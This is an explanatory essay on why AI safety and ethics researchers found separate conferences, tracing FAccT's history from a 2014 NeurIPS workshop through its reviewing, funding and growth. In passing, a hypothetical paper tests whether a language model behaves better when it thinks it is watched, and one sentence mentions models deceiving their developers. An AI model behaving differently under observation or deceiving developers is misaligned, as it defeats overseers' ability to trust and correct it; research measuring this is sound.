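# Separate conferences for AI safety, and the example of FAccT

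## How research gets published in machine learning, and what a separate conference changes

Since 2018, several groups of researchers who study the risks and social effects of AI have founded their own conferences, separate from the large ones where most machine learning research appears. The best known is ACM FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which grew out of a workshop. Later ones cover machine learning security, AI policy, and alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

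The three dominant general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). AAAI, named after the association that runs it, is the comparable conference for AI as a whole.

The new conferences draw mainly on two areas of research. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems reliable, controllable and in line with human intentions, including very capable systems that do not exist yet. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. The large conferences barely distinguish between the two. ICML's 2026 call for papers lists ten topics, one of which, "trustworthy machine learning", includes both fairness and safety, along with privacy, interpretability and several other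 subjects.

The latest official figures come from fact sheets by NeurIPS (2025), ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026). Attendance includes people who followed online, and ICML counted its attendees on opening day.

| Conference | Attendance | Submissions | Accepted papers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | about 26,400 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICML 2026 | 22,789 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |
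| ICLR 2026 | 9,954 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27% |

NeurIPS 2026 is even bigger, with about 35,000 attendees and 7,896 main-track papers according to *NeurIPS 2026*, a field report for the cloud company Nebius (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026). The report's count of ICML papers is 200 lower than ICML's own. NeurIPS drew only 2,581 people in 2014, when the fairness workshop behind FAccT first met there, and 8,648 in 2018.

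### Why conferences count for more than journals

In most sciences, researchers present work at conferences and publish it later in journals. In machine learning, the conference paper is usually the final publication. Reviewers examine the whole paper, and the conference publishes it in its proceedings. A paper at one of the big three helps a young researcher's career more than most journal articles would.

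Machine learning researchers publish at conferences partly because of speed. For ICLR 2027, papers are due on September 16 and decisions on December 9, twelve weeks later. Journals take submissions all year, but they seldom promise a decision by a set date, and rounds of revision can take a long time. Conferences also provide an audience, which even good journals lack. The NeurIPS (2026) journal track gives poster space to 88 papers already accepted by three machine learning and statistics journals, so that more people notice them.

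Acceptance also matters outside the conference. In a post explaining the 2027 submission rules, ICLR's organisers write that peer review helps researchers decide what to read and pushes authors to make their work sounder. They also say it gives research credibility with policymakers and others who cannot check it themselves, and that institutions rely on it when awarding jobs, tenure and grants. A new conference can organise good reviewing in its first year, but it will need longer to persuade hiring committees that acceptance there is a sign of good work.

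### From submission to decision

The procedure is much the same at all three conferences. Authors upload an anonymous paper of eight or nine pages, plus references and appendices, to the website OpenReview. The reviewers are largely other authors, and ICML requires nearly every submission to supply one. According to the NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026), reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read. The organisers then use the bids to assign papers, excluding reviewers with conflicts of interest, such as having written a paper with one of the authors in the last three years. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, oversees the discussion of each paper and writes an overall assessment. Authors can also reply to the reviews. NeurIPS allows up to 10,000 characters per review but no revision of the paper before the decision, whereas ICLR lets authors upload revised versions during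 two weeks of public discussion.

NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs in 2025. Its submissions had more than doubled since 2020, when there were 9,467, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Su and Su, ICML's integrity chairs, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee.

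In a small subfield, this shortage can make it hard to find reviewers who know the topic. NeurIPS asks reviewers who feel unqualified to review a paper to tell the area chair, but that only helps if someone better qualified is free.

Reviewers' taste matters as well as their expertise. The ICLR organisers say that every reviewer judges both whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant. They regard correctness as mostly objective, though laborious to check, and significance as entirely subjective, adding that "research communities are defined by their collective taste in problems and solutions". This taste is probably the main thing a separate conference changes. At ICML a paper on alignment has to interest the machine learning community at large, and its reviewers may think the problem speculative or a matter for another field. The organisers of a dedicated venue can recruit reviewers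 who already think the problem worth solving. These reviewers will catch errors that generalists would miss, but they may also question fewer of the field's assumptions.

### The forms a subfield can choose from

A group can get more say over its own reviewing without starting a conference. It has five main options, which differ in who controls the reviewing, who attends, and whether the venue is archival. An archival venue formally publishes its papers, so they cannot appear again elsewhere, while a non-archival venue only hosts presentations of them.

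| Form | Who picks the reviewers | Archival? | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | The workshop's organisers | Usually not | People at the parent conference who choose that room |
| Track | Track chairs, whom the parent conference appoints | Yes, in the parent's proceedings | Everyone at the parent conference |
| Conference attached to a parent | Its own organisers | Usually | Its own registrants, and some who came for the parent |
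| Standalone conference | Its own organisers | Usually | Only people who made the trip for it |
| Journal | The editors | Yes | Nobody, unless a conference offers its papers a slot |

A workshop is the cheapest way to begin, since the parent conference provides the venue and the attendees. But organisers have to apply, and many are rejected. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops out of 454 valid proposals for this year's meeting, and ICLR accepted 40 of 122. Besides the quality of each proposal, the NeurIPS selection committee considered the balance among research areas, and each site had a limited number of rooms. A field that relies on a workshop for its annual meeting could therefore lose it in any year for reasons that have little to do with the field.

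Conference tracks are more stable. NeurIPS has a track for evaluations and datasets with its own reviewing guidelines, so reviewers can use criteria better suited to datasets than to algorithms. Papers in the track still carry the NeurIPS name, but the parent conference decides whether the track exists and who chairs it.

A conference attached to a larger one gives the subfield its own programme and reviewers, and people at the larger meeting can still drop in. A standalone conference loses that nearby audience and has to find its own rooms, but it can set its own dates. Its organisers can also invite lawyers, officials or philosophers who would not have gone to a machine learning conference. A journal needs no venue, and its reviewers can spend months on a long argument, which a conference timetable doesn't allow.

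### The rule against submitting twice

Reviewers' time is scarce, so the large conferences don't let authors submit the same paper to two archival venues. ICML bars any paper that is identical or substantially similar to one already published, accepted, or under review at another conference or journal. ICLR has the same rule and enforces it throughout the review period.

NeurIPS treats any other archival submission by an overlapping set of authors as prior work, and may reject both papers if publishing one would leave too little new in the other. It also prohibits authors from sending a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. If they break this rule, NeurIPS can reject the paper at any stage without review.

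All three make the same exception for workshops without published proceedings, so a paper can appear at one before, during or after its review at a large conference. Authors can also post a preprint, a version that anyone can read online. If a paper is rejected, they can submit it elsewhere. ICLR, for example, treats the papers it rejects as non-archival, though it keeps them online with their reviews and, once the decisions are out, their authors' names.

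### One paper, two routes

Suppose that in spring 2026 three researchers have written a paper on alignment. They propose a test for whether a language model behaves better when it has reason to think someone is watching.

The researchers could start with a workshop. ICML suggested April 24 as the date for submitting workshop papers and promised decisions by May 15. Full papers for NeurIPS were due on May 6, according to its list of dates, and the rules allow the researchers to submit there before they hear back from the workshop. In July they present a poster at the workshop in Seoul, where someone who works on similar tests points out a flaw in how they chose their prompts. When the NeurIPS reviews arrive on July 22, they cannot yet change the paper, but they can run an extra experiment to address the flaw and report it in their reply. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, they present it in December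 and it appears in the proceedings. If not, they can still submit it to ICML or ICLR, because the workshop doesn't prevent them from publishing it elsewhere.

The other route is an archival conference devoted to AI safety. Its reviewers know the earlier tests and understand why this one matters. They accept the paper, the conference publishes it, and the researchers present it to a room where nearly everybody cares about the question. After that, NeurIPS would count the published version as prior work and find nothing new in the same paper, while ICML and ICLR would refuse it outright. To reach those audiences, the researchers would have to write a substantially different paper, perhaps one that applies the test to many more models.

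So the authors have to choose before they know how NeurIPS would have judged the work. They could try NeurIPS first and submit to the dedicated conference only if they are rejected, but if many authors do that, the dedicated conference ends up with papers NeurIPS turned down. Its organisers can avoid the problem by making the conference non-archival or letting authors opt out of the proceedings, but then an acceptance is less useful to anyone who needs a formal publication.

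Publishing only in dedicated venues can also restrict how much researchers may submit to the large conferences, as became clear in 2026. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author only one submission on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. To qualify, a researcher needs at least one accepted paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which covers the big three, AAAI, several journals, and the main conferences in computer vision, language processing and robotics. The list omits FAccT, AIES (a conference on AI ethics and society) and IEEE SaTML (which covers machine learning security). A team that has published only at these excluded venues therefore faces the same limit as newcomers, however long its record. The organisers concede that the policy may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers, and they invite suggestions for the list. One co-author with a single paper at a listed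 venue is enough to lift the limit, so it affects groups that have left the large conferences completely.

### Four ways to measure reach

The usual worry about a separate conference is that its work doesn't reach researchers outside its own community. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because there is no single way to measure that reach.

Attendance is the easiest figure to find, but it is the least informative about any one paper. Nobody at NeurIPS 2026 will look at more than a small fraction of its 7,896 papers, whereas most people at a meeting with forty papers may see all of them. You also can't tell from a headcount which fields the attendees come from. At ICML 2026, authors could choose to have their paper appear in the proceedings without presenting it.

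Citations are better evidence that somebody used the work, but they take years to build up and leave out engineers and officials who read papers without writing them. A citation total also includes citations from the conference's own community, which don't show whether the work reached anyone outside it. And since most machine learning papers circulate as preprints, people may cite a paper without having found it through the conference.

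When a fairness researcher and a specialist in optimisation write a paper together, it shows that they have been in contact. But counts of co-authored papers miss people who read and use another field's work without collaborating, and people who carry ideas between fields by publishing alone in both. The counts also depend on how the analyst sorts researchers into fields.

Most founders of a venue would presumably care most about the uptake of methods, which is the hardest of the four to count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method, and it became a standard part of how companies train chatbots. But companies do not always disclose which methods they use, and researchers tend to stop citing a technique once it is well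 known. Even when the uptake is clear, as it is here, it is hard to say how much of it is due to the venue where the work first appeared.

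## From fairness workshop to conference: how FAccT was founded

FAccT began as a one-day workshop at NeurIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of automated decisions, organised the workshop and called it Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML.

The workshop was partly a response to a 90-day White House review of big data that President Obama had called for early in 2014. The review warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and recommended more research and technical expertise to prevent this. Hardt and Barocas wrote in their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, that the workshop "takes up this call". They wanted to treat discrimination and opacity both as limits on how people could use machine learning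 and as problems that new algorithms might help solve.

Their questions for machine learning researchers were mostly technical. They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, could stay accurate without discriminating, and which mathematical definitions of fairness were meaningful. They also asked whether a classifier would still work once the public knew what it relied on. For example, applicants may take up a habit once they hear that a lender rewards it. The remaining questions were about classifiers that people can interpret and ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy.

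Cathy O'Neil, who was writing a book on these problems, spoke on the closing panel and described the day in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). As far as she knew, nobody else was working on the subject when she started in 2011, but the workshop brought together people from law, computer science and policy. Michael Tschantz reported an experiment with simulated web users who differed only in gender. Google showed the "men" far more ads that appeared to be for jobs paying over $200,000 but were really for career coaching. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups and policymakers in Washington.

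Kroll, Hanna Wallach and Sorelle Friedler gave talks at the 2014 workshop, and Friedler's was on joint work with Suresh Venkatasubramanian. By 2016 all four were organising FAT/ML with Hardt and Barocas.

### Where the workshop met

FAT/ML met five times between 2014 and 2018, and only the first time at NeurIPS.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Held with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st FAT/ML | 12 December 2014 | Montreal | NeurIPS |
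| 2nd FAT/ML | 11 July 2015 | Lille | ICML |
| 3rd FAT/ML | 18 November 2016 | New York | Two events on data transparency |
| 4th FAT/ML | August 2017 | Nova Scotia | KDD (probably) |
| First FAT* conference | 23–24 February 2018 | New York | None |
| 5th FAT/ML | 14–15 July 2018 | Stockholm | ICML |

The details of the second meeting come from a call for papers that the Slovenian blog Podatkovje reposted as *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). The evidence for 2017 is indirect. Skirpan and Gorelick's *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) covers the workshop's subject, but its header names only KDD, a data mining conference that met in Nova Scotia that August.

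The 2016 meeting seems to be the closest precursor to the later conference. According to FAT/ML's *CALL FOR PAPERS*, the organisers scheduled it alongside the Data Transparency Lab's conference and a new workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT). According to Princeton CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, FAT/ML developed techniques for people who build algorithmic systems, while DAT studied existing systems, usually from the outside. The DAT organisers said they wanted to start an interdisciplinary community, and they recruited reviewers from law and media studies as well as computing.

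Princeton CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency* reports that the workshop's organizers accepted 15 papers, more than they had planned, and still had to turn good ones away. Barocas helped them find a room at New York University (NYU), where FAT/ML was also meeting. UnBias' *algorithms transparency and accountability in the digital economy* (2016), from the same month, already calls FAT/ML a "community conference". The first FAT* conference opened at NYU fifteen months later.

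So fairness researchers did not walk out of the large machine learning conferences in 2018. Two of the four workshops before FAT* had probably already met elsewhere, and five months after FAT* the workshop returned to ICML, this time for two days. Someone had evidently proposed a fairness workshop for NeurIPS in 2018 too, because the organisers of an ethics workshop there, the *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*, described theirs as a complement to "the FATML proposal".

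For a while the workshop and the conference complemented each other. In 2018 FAT/ML accepted non-archival papers of up to four pages, while FAT* called for papers of eight to ten pages and welcomed expanded workshop papers. A researcher could present a short version at ICML in Stockholm in mid-July, consider the comments, and submit the full paper to FAT* by its 23 August deadline.

### Why the founders wanted a conference

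By 2017 workshops on fairness and related subjects had spread across computer science. Besides FAT/ML and DAT, they included FAT/REC for recommender systems, Ethics in NLP for language processing, and the *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web*, scheduled for Perth that April. Someone studying bias in search advertising and someone studying bias in film recommendations could easily attend different meetings and never hear of each other's work.

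In an advance notice, the organisers of FAT* said that the conference built on several years of these workshops and would bring together "a diverse community". The name reflected this breadth. Benthall explains in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that the asterisk, pronounced "star", is a wildcard. In computing, a wildcard stands for any characters, so FAT* covers FAT/ML, FAT/REC and any similar events that might follow.

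Barocas was general chair of the first conference, in 2018. According to a biography from that year, World Science Festival's *Solon Barocas*, he helped to launch FAT* as "a stand-alone conference to tackle these issues across computer science". In a press release of 30 January 2018, available on the ACM FAccT website, the organisers said they also wanted to bring technical researchers together with scholars from law, public policy and the social sciences. In it, Barocas described a community "uniquely committed to practical responses" to the legal, policy and ethical problems that computing had raised.

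These statements contain no complaints about NeurIPS or ICML. Subfields often leave the large conferences because reviewers there don't value their work, but the founders of FAT* said they started a conference because their subject had outgrown machine learning and no existing conference covered all of it. They may also have had grievances that they chose not to air in a press release. Still, the stated reason fits what they did. They had been meeting with other groups since 2016, and they kept the ICML workshop going after they had their own conference.

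### The first conference

FAT* met at NYU's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. It had no parent conference, unlike AIES, which started the same year alongside AAAI. The organisers expected over 450 people and streamed the talks. In *CFP*, the call for papers for the following year, Ekstrand reported that the meeting had sold out with 450 attendees. NeurIPS had about nineteen times as many in 2018.

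Ekstrand also gave the acceptance rate as 25%. The conference accepted 17 papers, which implies roughly 70 submissions. The organisers had a committee of 46 researchers from many disciplines to handle them. The programme also included six tutorials. The keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor of government and technology, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia.

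The best paper awards showed what kind of work the organisers hoped to attract. Menon and Williamson won one for a focused technical contribution, which worked out how much accuracy a classifier must give up to become fairer. Chouldechova and colleagues won the other for a case study of a system that helps child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, assess calls about possible maltreatment. Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, praised the case study for combining statistics with social context and called it "an example of the type of work we hope FAT* continues to encourage".

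Sebastian Benthall, then at NYU, wrote afterwards that the meeting was successful and promising but still too attached to technical fixes. Many speakers turned ethical demands into mathematics, and few criticised the big technology companies directly. More of them studied software used by city governments. His most telling example was the discussion of *Gender Shades*, a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that had shown that commercial facial analysis made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin. The speakers reported with pride that some of the companies had since improved their software, but part of the audience found it hard to celebrate better surveillance technology. They disagreed about whether anyone should build the system at all, a question that a purely technical meeting probably would not have discussed for long.

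### Finding the right reviewers

FAT* covered several disciplines, so for 2018 it sorted submissions into six topics, each with its own chairs, to match papers with suitable reviewers. Several topics reflected the earlier workshops. "Measurement and Algorithm Audits" had been DAT's subject, and recommender systems and language processing were also included. Law, policy and social science shared one topic, and the other five were in computing.

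The 2019 conference had eight tracks, and again only one was mainly for people outside computing. Ryan Calo and Sandra Wachter chaired that track, which covered law, policy and critical analysis. ACM FAccT's list of that year's committees shows that many machine learning researchers had stayed involved. Hardt and Been Kim of Google, for example, were two of the four chairs of the statistics and machine learning track.

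The larger change came in 2020, when the new tracks were computer science, law, social sciences and humanities, practice, and education. A member of the new social sciences and humanities committee explained the change in AoIR's _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers. FAT* had been "primarily a Computer Science + Law conference", the member wrote, and was now responding to critics who said that fairness would take more than a computational tweak. The general chairs, Mireille Hildebrandt and Carlos Castillo, said in their welcome to ACM FAT* (2020) that separate selection committees would ensure high standards in each discipline, but they still described the programme as "centered on computer science".

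Separate tracks could have split the conference into several small ones, so ACM FAT* added a second stage of review. Once a paper had good reviews from specialists in its own track, someone from a different track reviewed it too. For instance, a legal scholar might check whether a statistical paper had misread discrimination law. This second stage took most of the four weeks between 18 September and 15 October 2019, yet authors still had decisions about twelve weeks after submitting. The same call for papers excluded position papers, although the 2018 call had invited them.

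All fifteen paper sessions in 2020 took place in one plenary room, so everybody could hear the same talks. The conference accepted papers by lawyers as well as computer scientists, but the two groups seem to have had trouble following each other. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, welcomed the new tracks but thought eight minutes per talk was too short for such a mixed audience, especially when speakers filled their slides with equations. He suggested giving newcomers standard background material before the meeting.

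### Publishing the papers, or choosing not to

The first proceedings appeared in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a series that also publishes ICML's papers. (The conference's website now names the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but the volume is number 81 of PMLR.) In 2019 the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, which has published the proceedings since. The founders don't discuss the move in their statements, but ACM was a natural choice for a conference meant to cover all of computing, because papers in PMLR look like machine learning research whatever their subject.

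ACM has to approve the conference's budget, but otherwise the conference governs itself. Under ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2023), which the steering committee first ratified in January 2020, that committee votes on each year's general chairs and location. An executive committee of seven to nine people then helps choose the programme chairs, who decide how to organise the reviewing.

From the start, FAT* let authors choose a non-archival option, because publishing in conference proceedings is awkward for lawyers and sociologists, who usually need a journal article. They still had to submit a full paper, pass the same review and give the talk, but only an abstract appeared in the proceedings. Reviewers weren't told which option the authors had picked, in case it influenced them. A non-archival paper could be under review at a journal at the same time.

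Two of the 17 papers in PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) are one page long. One, by Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, discusses the legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the other is a study of automated content moderation on social media. Non-archival abstracts later became somewhat more common. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a study of FAccT publications, collected 224 papers from the conference's first four years, of which 38, or about one in six, were such abstracts. This suggests that a strictly archival conference would have lost some authors.

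The organisers also chose dates that let people from different fields attend both FAT* and their usual conference. Veale pointed out in _ACM FAT* 2020 Barcelona, Full Call for Papers_ that the January meeting fell between CPDP, a data protection conference in Brussels, and AAAI, an AI conference in New York.

### CRAFT

Some of the people with most to say about automated decisions don't write research papers. For the 2020 meeting, the organisers created CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency) to invite criticism of the field from artists, activists and advocates as well as scholars. According to Shin, they modelled it on a NeurIPS 2018 workshop about correcting bad trends in machine learning, so they were still borrowing ideas from NeurIPS after setting up a separate conference.

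CRAFT ran on the afternoons of 29 and 30 January, after the day's papers. On the first afternoon eight sessions ran at once, one of them at the offices of the telecoms company Telefónica. Shin went to a panel on when engineers should refuse to build a system and another on disability. The second panel raised a problem that standard fairness methods handle badly. Many disabled people don't disclose their disability, and disabilities vary so much that it is hard to collect representative data or audit a system for bias. Shin thought these sessions made up for the one-way format of the talks.

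Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that the conference absorbs critics' work, including their work in CRAFT, and uses it to lend credibility to a technical and apolitical kind of AI ethics. They wanted more room for activists who could speak directly about the harm algorithms had done. This is a fair worry about any programme that runs beside the papers, because the published proceedings are what hiring committees and other researchers see afterwards.

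### Money from technology companies

The funders of the first conference included Facebook's research division, the MacArthur Foundation, and Google, whose ads Tschantz had tested in 2014. On the FAT* home page, the organisers called the money "grants and unrestricted gifts". Sponsorship kept registration cheap, which the by-laws describe as essential to attracting a diverse audience, but some of the money came from companies whose products attendees were studying.

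The conference responded by separating funding from decision-making. According to ACM FAccT's FAQ, sponsors may give only unrestricted funds and have no say in the programme. Their employees can review papers, but not those of colleagues at the same company.

Young and colleagues argued that these rules miss the main problem, because technology companies also pay the salaries of many of the conference's organisers. They criticised a 2021 conference paper in which a university team audited hiring software made by the company Pymetrics. Pymetrics had funded the team and agreed the limits of the audit with it, and four of the paper's eight authors were company employees, including the chief executive. Rules about conference sponsors don't address this kind of conflict of interest, which arose before the paper was submitted. Young and colleagues wanted the conference to learn from medicine, where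 researchers have studied for decades how industry funding affects results.

The rules did become stricter. In July 2022, a month after Young and colleagues presented their paper at FAccT, the steering committee required members of the executive committee to disclose their employers, funding and financial interests. In October 2023 it told the sponsorship chairs to aim for no more than 20% of sponsorship money from any one source, and said the conference should publish what each sponsor gave and received. It also barred employees of for-profit companies from joining the executive committee while another was serving. The by-laws don't record whether the paper prompted any of these changes, which concern the people who run the conference more than the authors who publish there.

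### From FAT* to FAccT

At the 2019 meeting in Atlanta, the organisers announced that the conference would change its name. They spent a year consulting the community and checking alternatives before settling on FAccT, which stands for the same three words. The official reason is "to support greater inclusion". The conference doesn't elaborate, but presumably the objection was that "fat" is a common insult.

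The by-laws date the name change to 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting began, but the website puts it immediately after the meeting. The Barcelona proceedings still carry the old name. In dblp's list of all the proceedings, *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, the new name first appears in 2021.

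## What FAccT became after it left

The founders of FAT* wanted a conference that covered far more than machine learning. Laufer and colleagues studied its first four years, 2018 to 2021, to see what it had become. Three of the five had a long-standing interest in the conference's work, and they said they began the study already convinced that it needed a wider range of topics, politics and methods.

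They coded all 224 papers by hand for topic, research design, application and dataset. They also ran a topic model on the full-length papers. This statistical method finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each paper as a mixture of those groups. Next, they built a citation network of FAccT papers, the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. They used an algorithm to split the network into communities, which are clusters of papers that cite each other more than they cite the rest. Finally, they emailed a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers.

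### The first four years of papers

Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, and transparency and accountability in 26% each (a paper could have several topics). Laufer and colleagues classed 61.3% of papers as science and engineering and 29.7% as humanities, social sciences and arts. About a tenth were on law.

Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between social groups, for example by checking whether a lender's software turns down more women than men. Few examined whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards, with little discussion of regulation.

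The topic model and the citation network gave similar results. One of the largest citation communities combined fairness and machine learning, which could have formed separate clusters. Others dealt with bias in computer vision and in language processing. FAccT describes its subject as "socio-technical systems", which need not involve machine learning, but one survey respondent could not remember reading a FAccT paper unrelated to machine learning.

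Papers on law, social science and ethics became more common over the four years, and by 2021 these subjects together formed one of the main themes. The disciplinary tracks that the organisers introduced in 2020 may have helped, but the study ends only a year later.

### What sixty replies can show

Only 60 of the 918 people answered the survey, a response rate of 6.5%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave FAccT an average of 3.95 for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines. They rated the effect of the mixture of reviewers on the quality of peer review at 3.11 on average, near the middle of the scale.

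These averages can't be taken as the opinion of the whole community, because people chose whether to respond. The standard errors, about 0.2 in both cases, cover only the chance variation in a random sample. If the 860 people who didn't answer the question about exposure would have given an average of 3, the average for all 918 would have been 3.06. The mailing list also left out authors whose papers FAccT had rejected, unless they had another role there, and machine learning researchers who had never taken part.

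The gap between the two scores is more reliable, because mostly the same people gave both. Respondents clearly thought FAccT was better at introducing them to other fields than at using those fields to review papers.

The written answers show that some people close to the conference hold certain opinions, but not how common those opinions are. Several respondents wanted separate pools of reviewers for each kind of expertise, while another warned that this would create silos. One described several situations in which people had spoken about engineers with "true disdain". Another worried that FAccT might harm the ordinary computer science conferences by isolating people who do "values-oriented work" from the main technical community. This is the central objection to separate venues, and someone close to the conference raised it, but a single comment doesn't show that it is right.

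### Growth since then

FAccT's programme chairs now publish an account of each year's reviewing. The figures for 2024 to 2026 come from FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026).

| Year | Submissions | Accepted papers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 70 | 17 | 25% |
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 27% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33% |

Attendance has grown far more slowly than submissions, which rose more than elevenfold between 2018 and 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, about 630 people attended FAccT in 2025, including those online, only 40% more than in 2018. NeurIPS had about nineteen times as many attendees as FAT* in 2018 and about forty-two times as many as FAccT in 2025. FAccT also had fewer than three attendees per accepted paper in 2025, so authors probably made up much of the audience.

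Acceptance rose in 2026 partly because FAccT runs its own reviewing and could change the procedure. Its chairs adopted the journals' practice of asking authors to revise and resubmit. In the first round they accepted 109 papers and sent 304 back with requests for changes. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise, and 216 of those papers were accepted, making up two thirds of the final programme. The procedure annoyed some authors who made every change the reviewers wanted and were still rejected. The chairs want their successors to explain that making the changes is necessary for acceptance but does not guarantee it.

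FAccT is short of reviewers despite being a separate conference. The number of reviewers fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, while submissions rose by 21%. The chairs required authors to sign up to review, as the large conferences do, but still had to find emergency replacements for reviewers who stopped responding. They now recommend a limit of four or five papers per reviewer.

### How wide the tent is

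FAccT's organisers describe the conference as a "big tent". In place of the old tracks, authors now assign their papers to focus areas. The main focus areas of the 325 papers accepted in 2026 were:

| Focus area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 |
| Power and practice | 40 |
| System development and deployment | 32 |
| Law and policy | 30 |
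| Normative foundations and implications | 30 |

Law and policy accounted for 9% of the papers, about the same share as Laufer and colleagues classed as law in the first four years. The categories differ, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that lawyers have taken a larger role.

Authors also use the non-archival option less often now. The founders created it for people who need journal publications, and it lets them publish only an abstract at the conference. In 2025, 11 of the 218 accepted papers, or about one in twenty, appeared only as abstracts, compared with about one in six in the first four years. Perhaps fewer lawyers and social scientists are submitting papers, or more of them now find a conference paper acceptable.

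FAccT competes with the large conferences in its largest area, evaluations. In 2025 more than half of all submissions carried that label, so many that the chairs called it "somewhat uninformative" for matching papers to reviewers. A researcher who has tested a language model for bias could reasonably submit to either FAccT or the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets.

FAccT's *Strategic Plan* excludes work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of a problem, or that is "focused on purely hypothetical sociotechnical problems". Much AI safety research concerns systems that nobody has built yet. A study of how a future model might deceive its developers could be out of scope however good it was. This is probably one reason safety researchers started their own venues.

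### Fairness research at the large conferences

If FAccT had drawn fairness research away from machine learning conferences, little of it should remain there. The AI Index reports have the best available counts, based on keyword searches of papers accepted at six conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, FAccT and AIES. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found 57 papers on fairness and bias at these conferences in 2019 and 408 in 2024. The 2026 edition found 462 in 2025.

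These totals include FAccT's papers, but FAccT can't account for most of them. Stanford HAI classed 147 of FAccT's 2025 papers (67%) as "responsible AI", a label that covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. Even if all 147 were about fairness, the other five conferences published at least 315 fairness papers. AIES presumably published some of these, but the other four are so much larger that they probably published most.

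In 2025, NeurIPS published roughly 420 papers on responsible AI, nearly three times as many as FAccT did, though they made up only 8% of the papers at NeurIPS. ICML and ICLR had similar shares.

It is harder to say how those shares have changed. The 2026 edition describes them as flat since 2019, but according to the 2025 edition, the share at NeurIPS fell from 13.8% to 9.0% between 2023 and 2024, while the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. Swings that large in one year suggest the keyword search is imprecise. It also misses about a third of the papers at FAccT, where nearly all of them ought to qualify.

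Another problem is that these series begin in 2019, after the first FAT* conference, so they can't provide a comparison of before and after. An older count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2021 Report* partly fills the gap. It found that ethics-related words in the titles of papers at AI conferences had become more common since 2015, though they were still rare, with no sign of a collapse in 2018.

The large conferences kept other links to the subject. Black in AI, whose workshops meet alongside NeurIPS, had 2.6 times as many attendees in 2019 as in 2017. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. It seems unlikely that everyone who cared about such questions had gone to FAccT.

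However, a count of papers doesn't show whether the work that stayed is the same kind of work. An interview study with welfare claimants doesn't fit into NeurIPS as easily as a new algorithm for fairer classification. Even if FAccT didn't change the number of fairness papers at NeurIPS, it may have drawn away most of the social scientists who would have argued with their authors.

### Who cites whom

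Laufer and colleagues' study came closest to measuring reach with its citation network. For each of the network's ten largest communities, they named the most-cited paper. Two of the ten came from NeurIPS in 2016, before FAT* existed. Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper on equality of opportunity was the most-cited paper in the community on fairness and machine learning. The other, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, was about gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. FAccT's authors therefore continued to build on work from the conference where their field began.

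FAccT papers were also the most cited in some research communities. *Gender Shades* was the most-cited paper on bias in vision, and a history of fairness testing by Hutchinson and Mitchell was the most cited in the community on racial disparities.

The network doesn't separate citations by venue. A citation of *Gender Shades* might come from a vision researcher at a large conference or from another FAccT author, so the published results can't show how often NeurIPS or ICML papers cite FAccT. The two databases behind the analysis were also incomplete, which is why Laufer and colleagues repeated it with both. A more direct test would use little more than reference lists to count how often one year's NeurIPS fairness papers cite FAccT, and vice versa.

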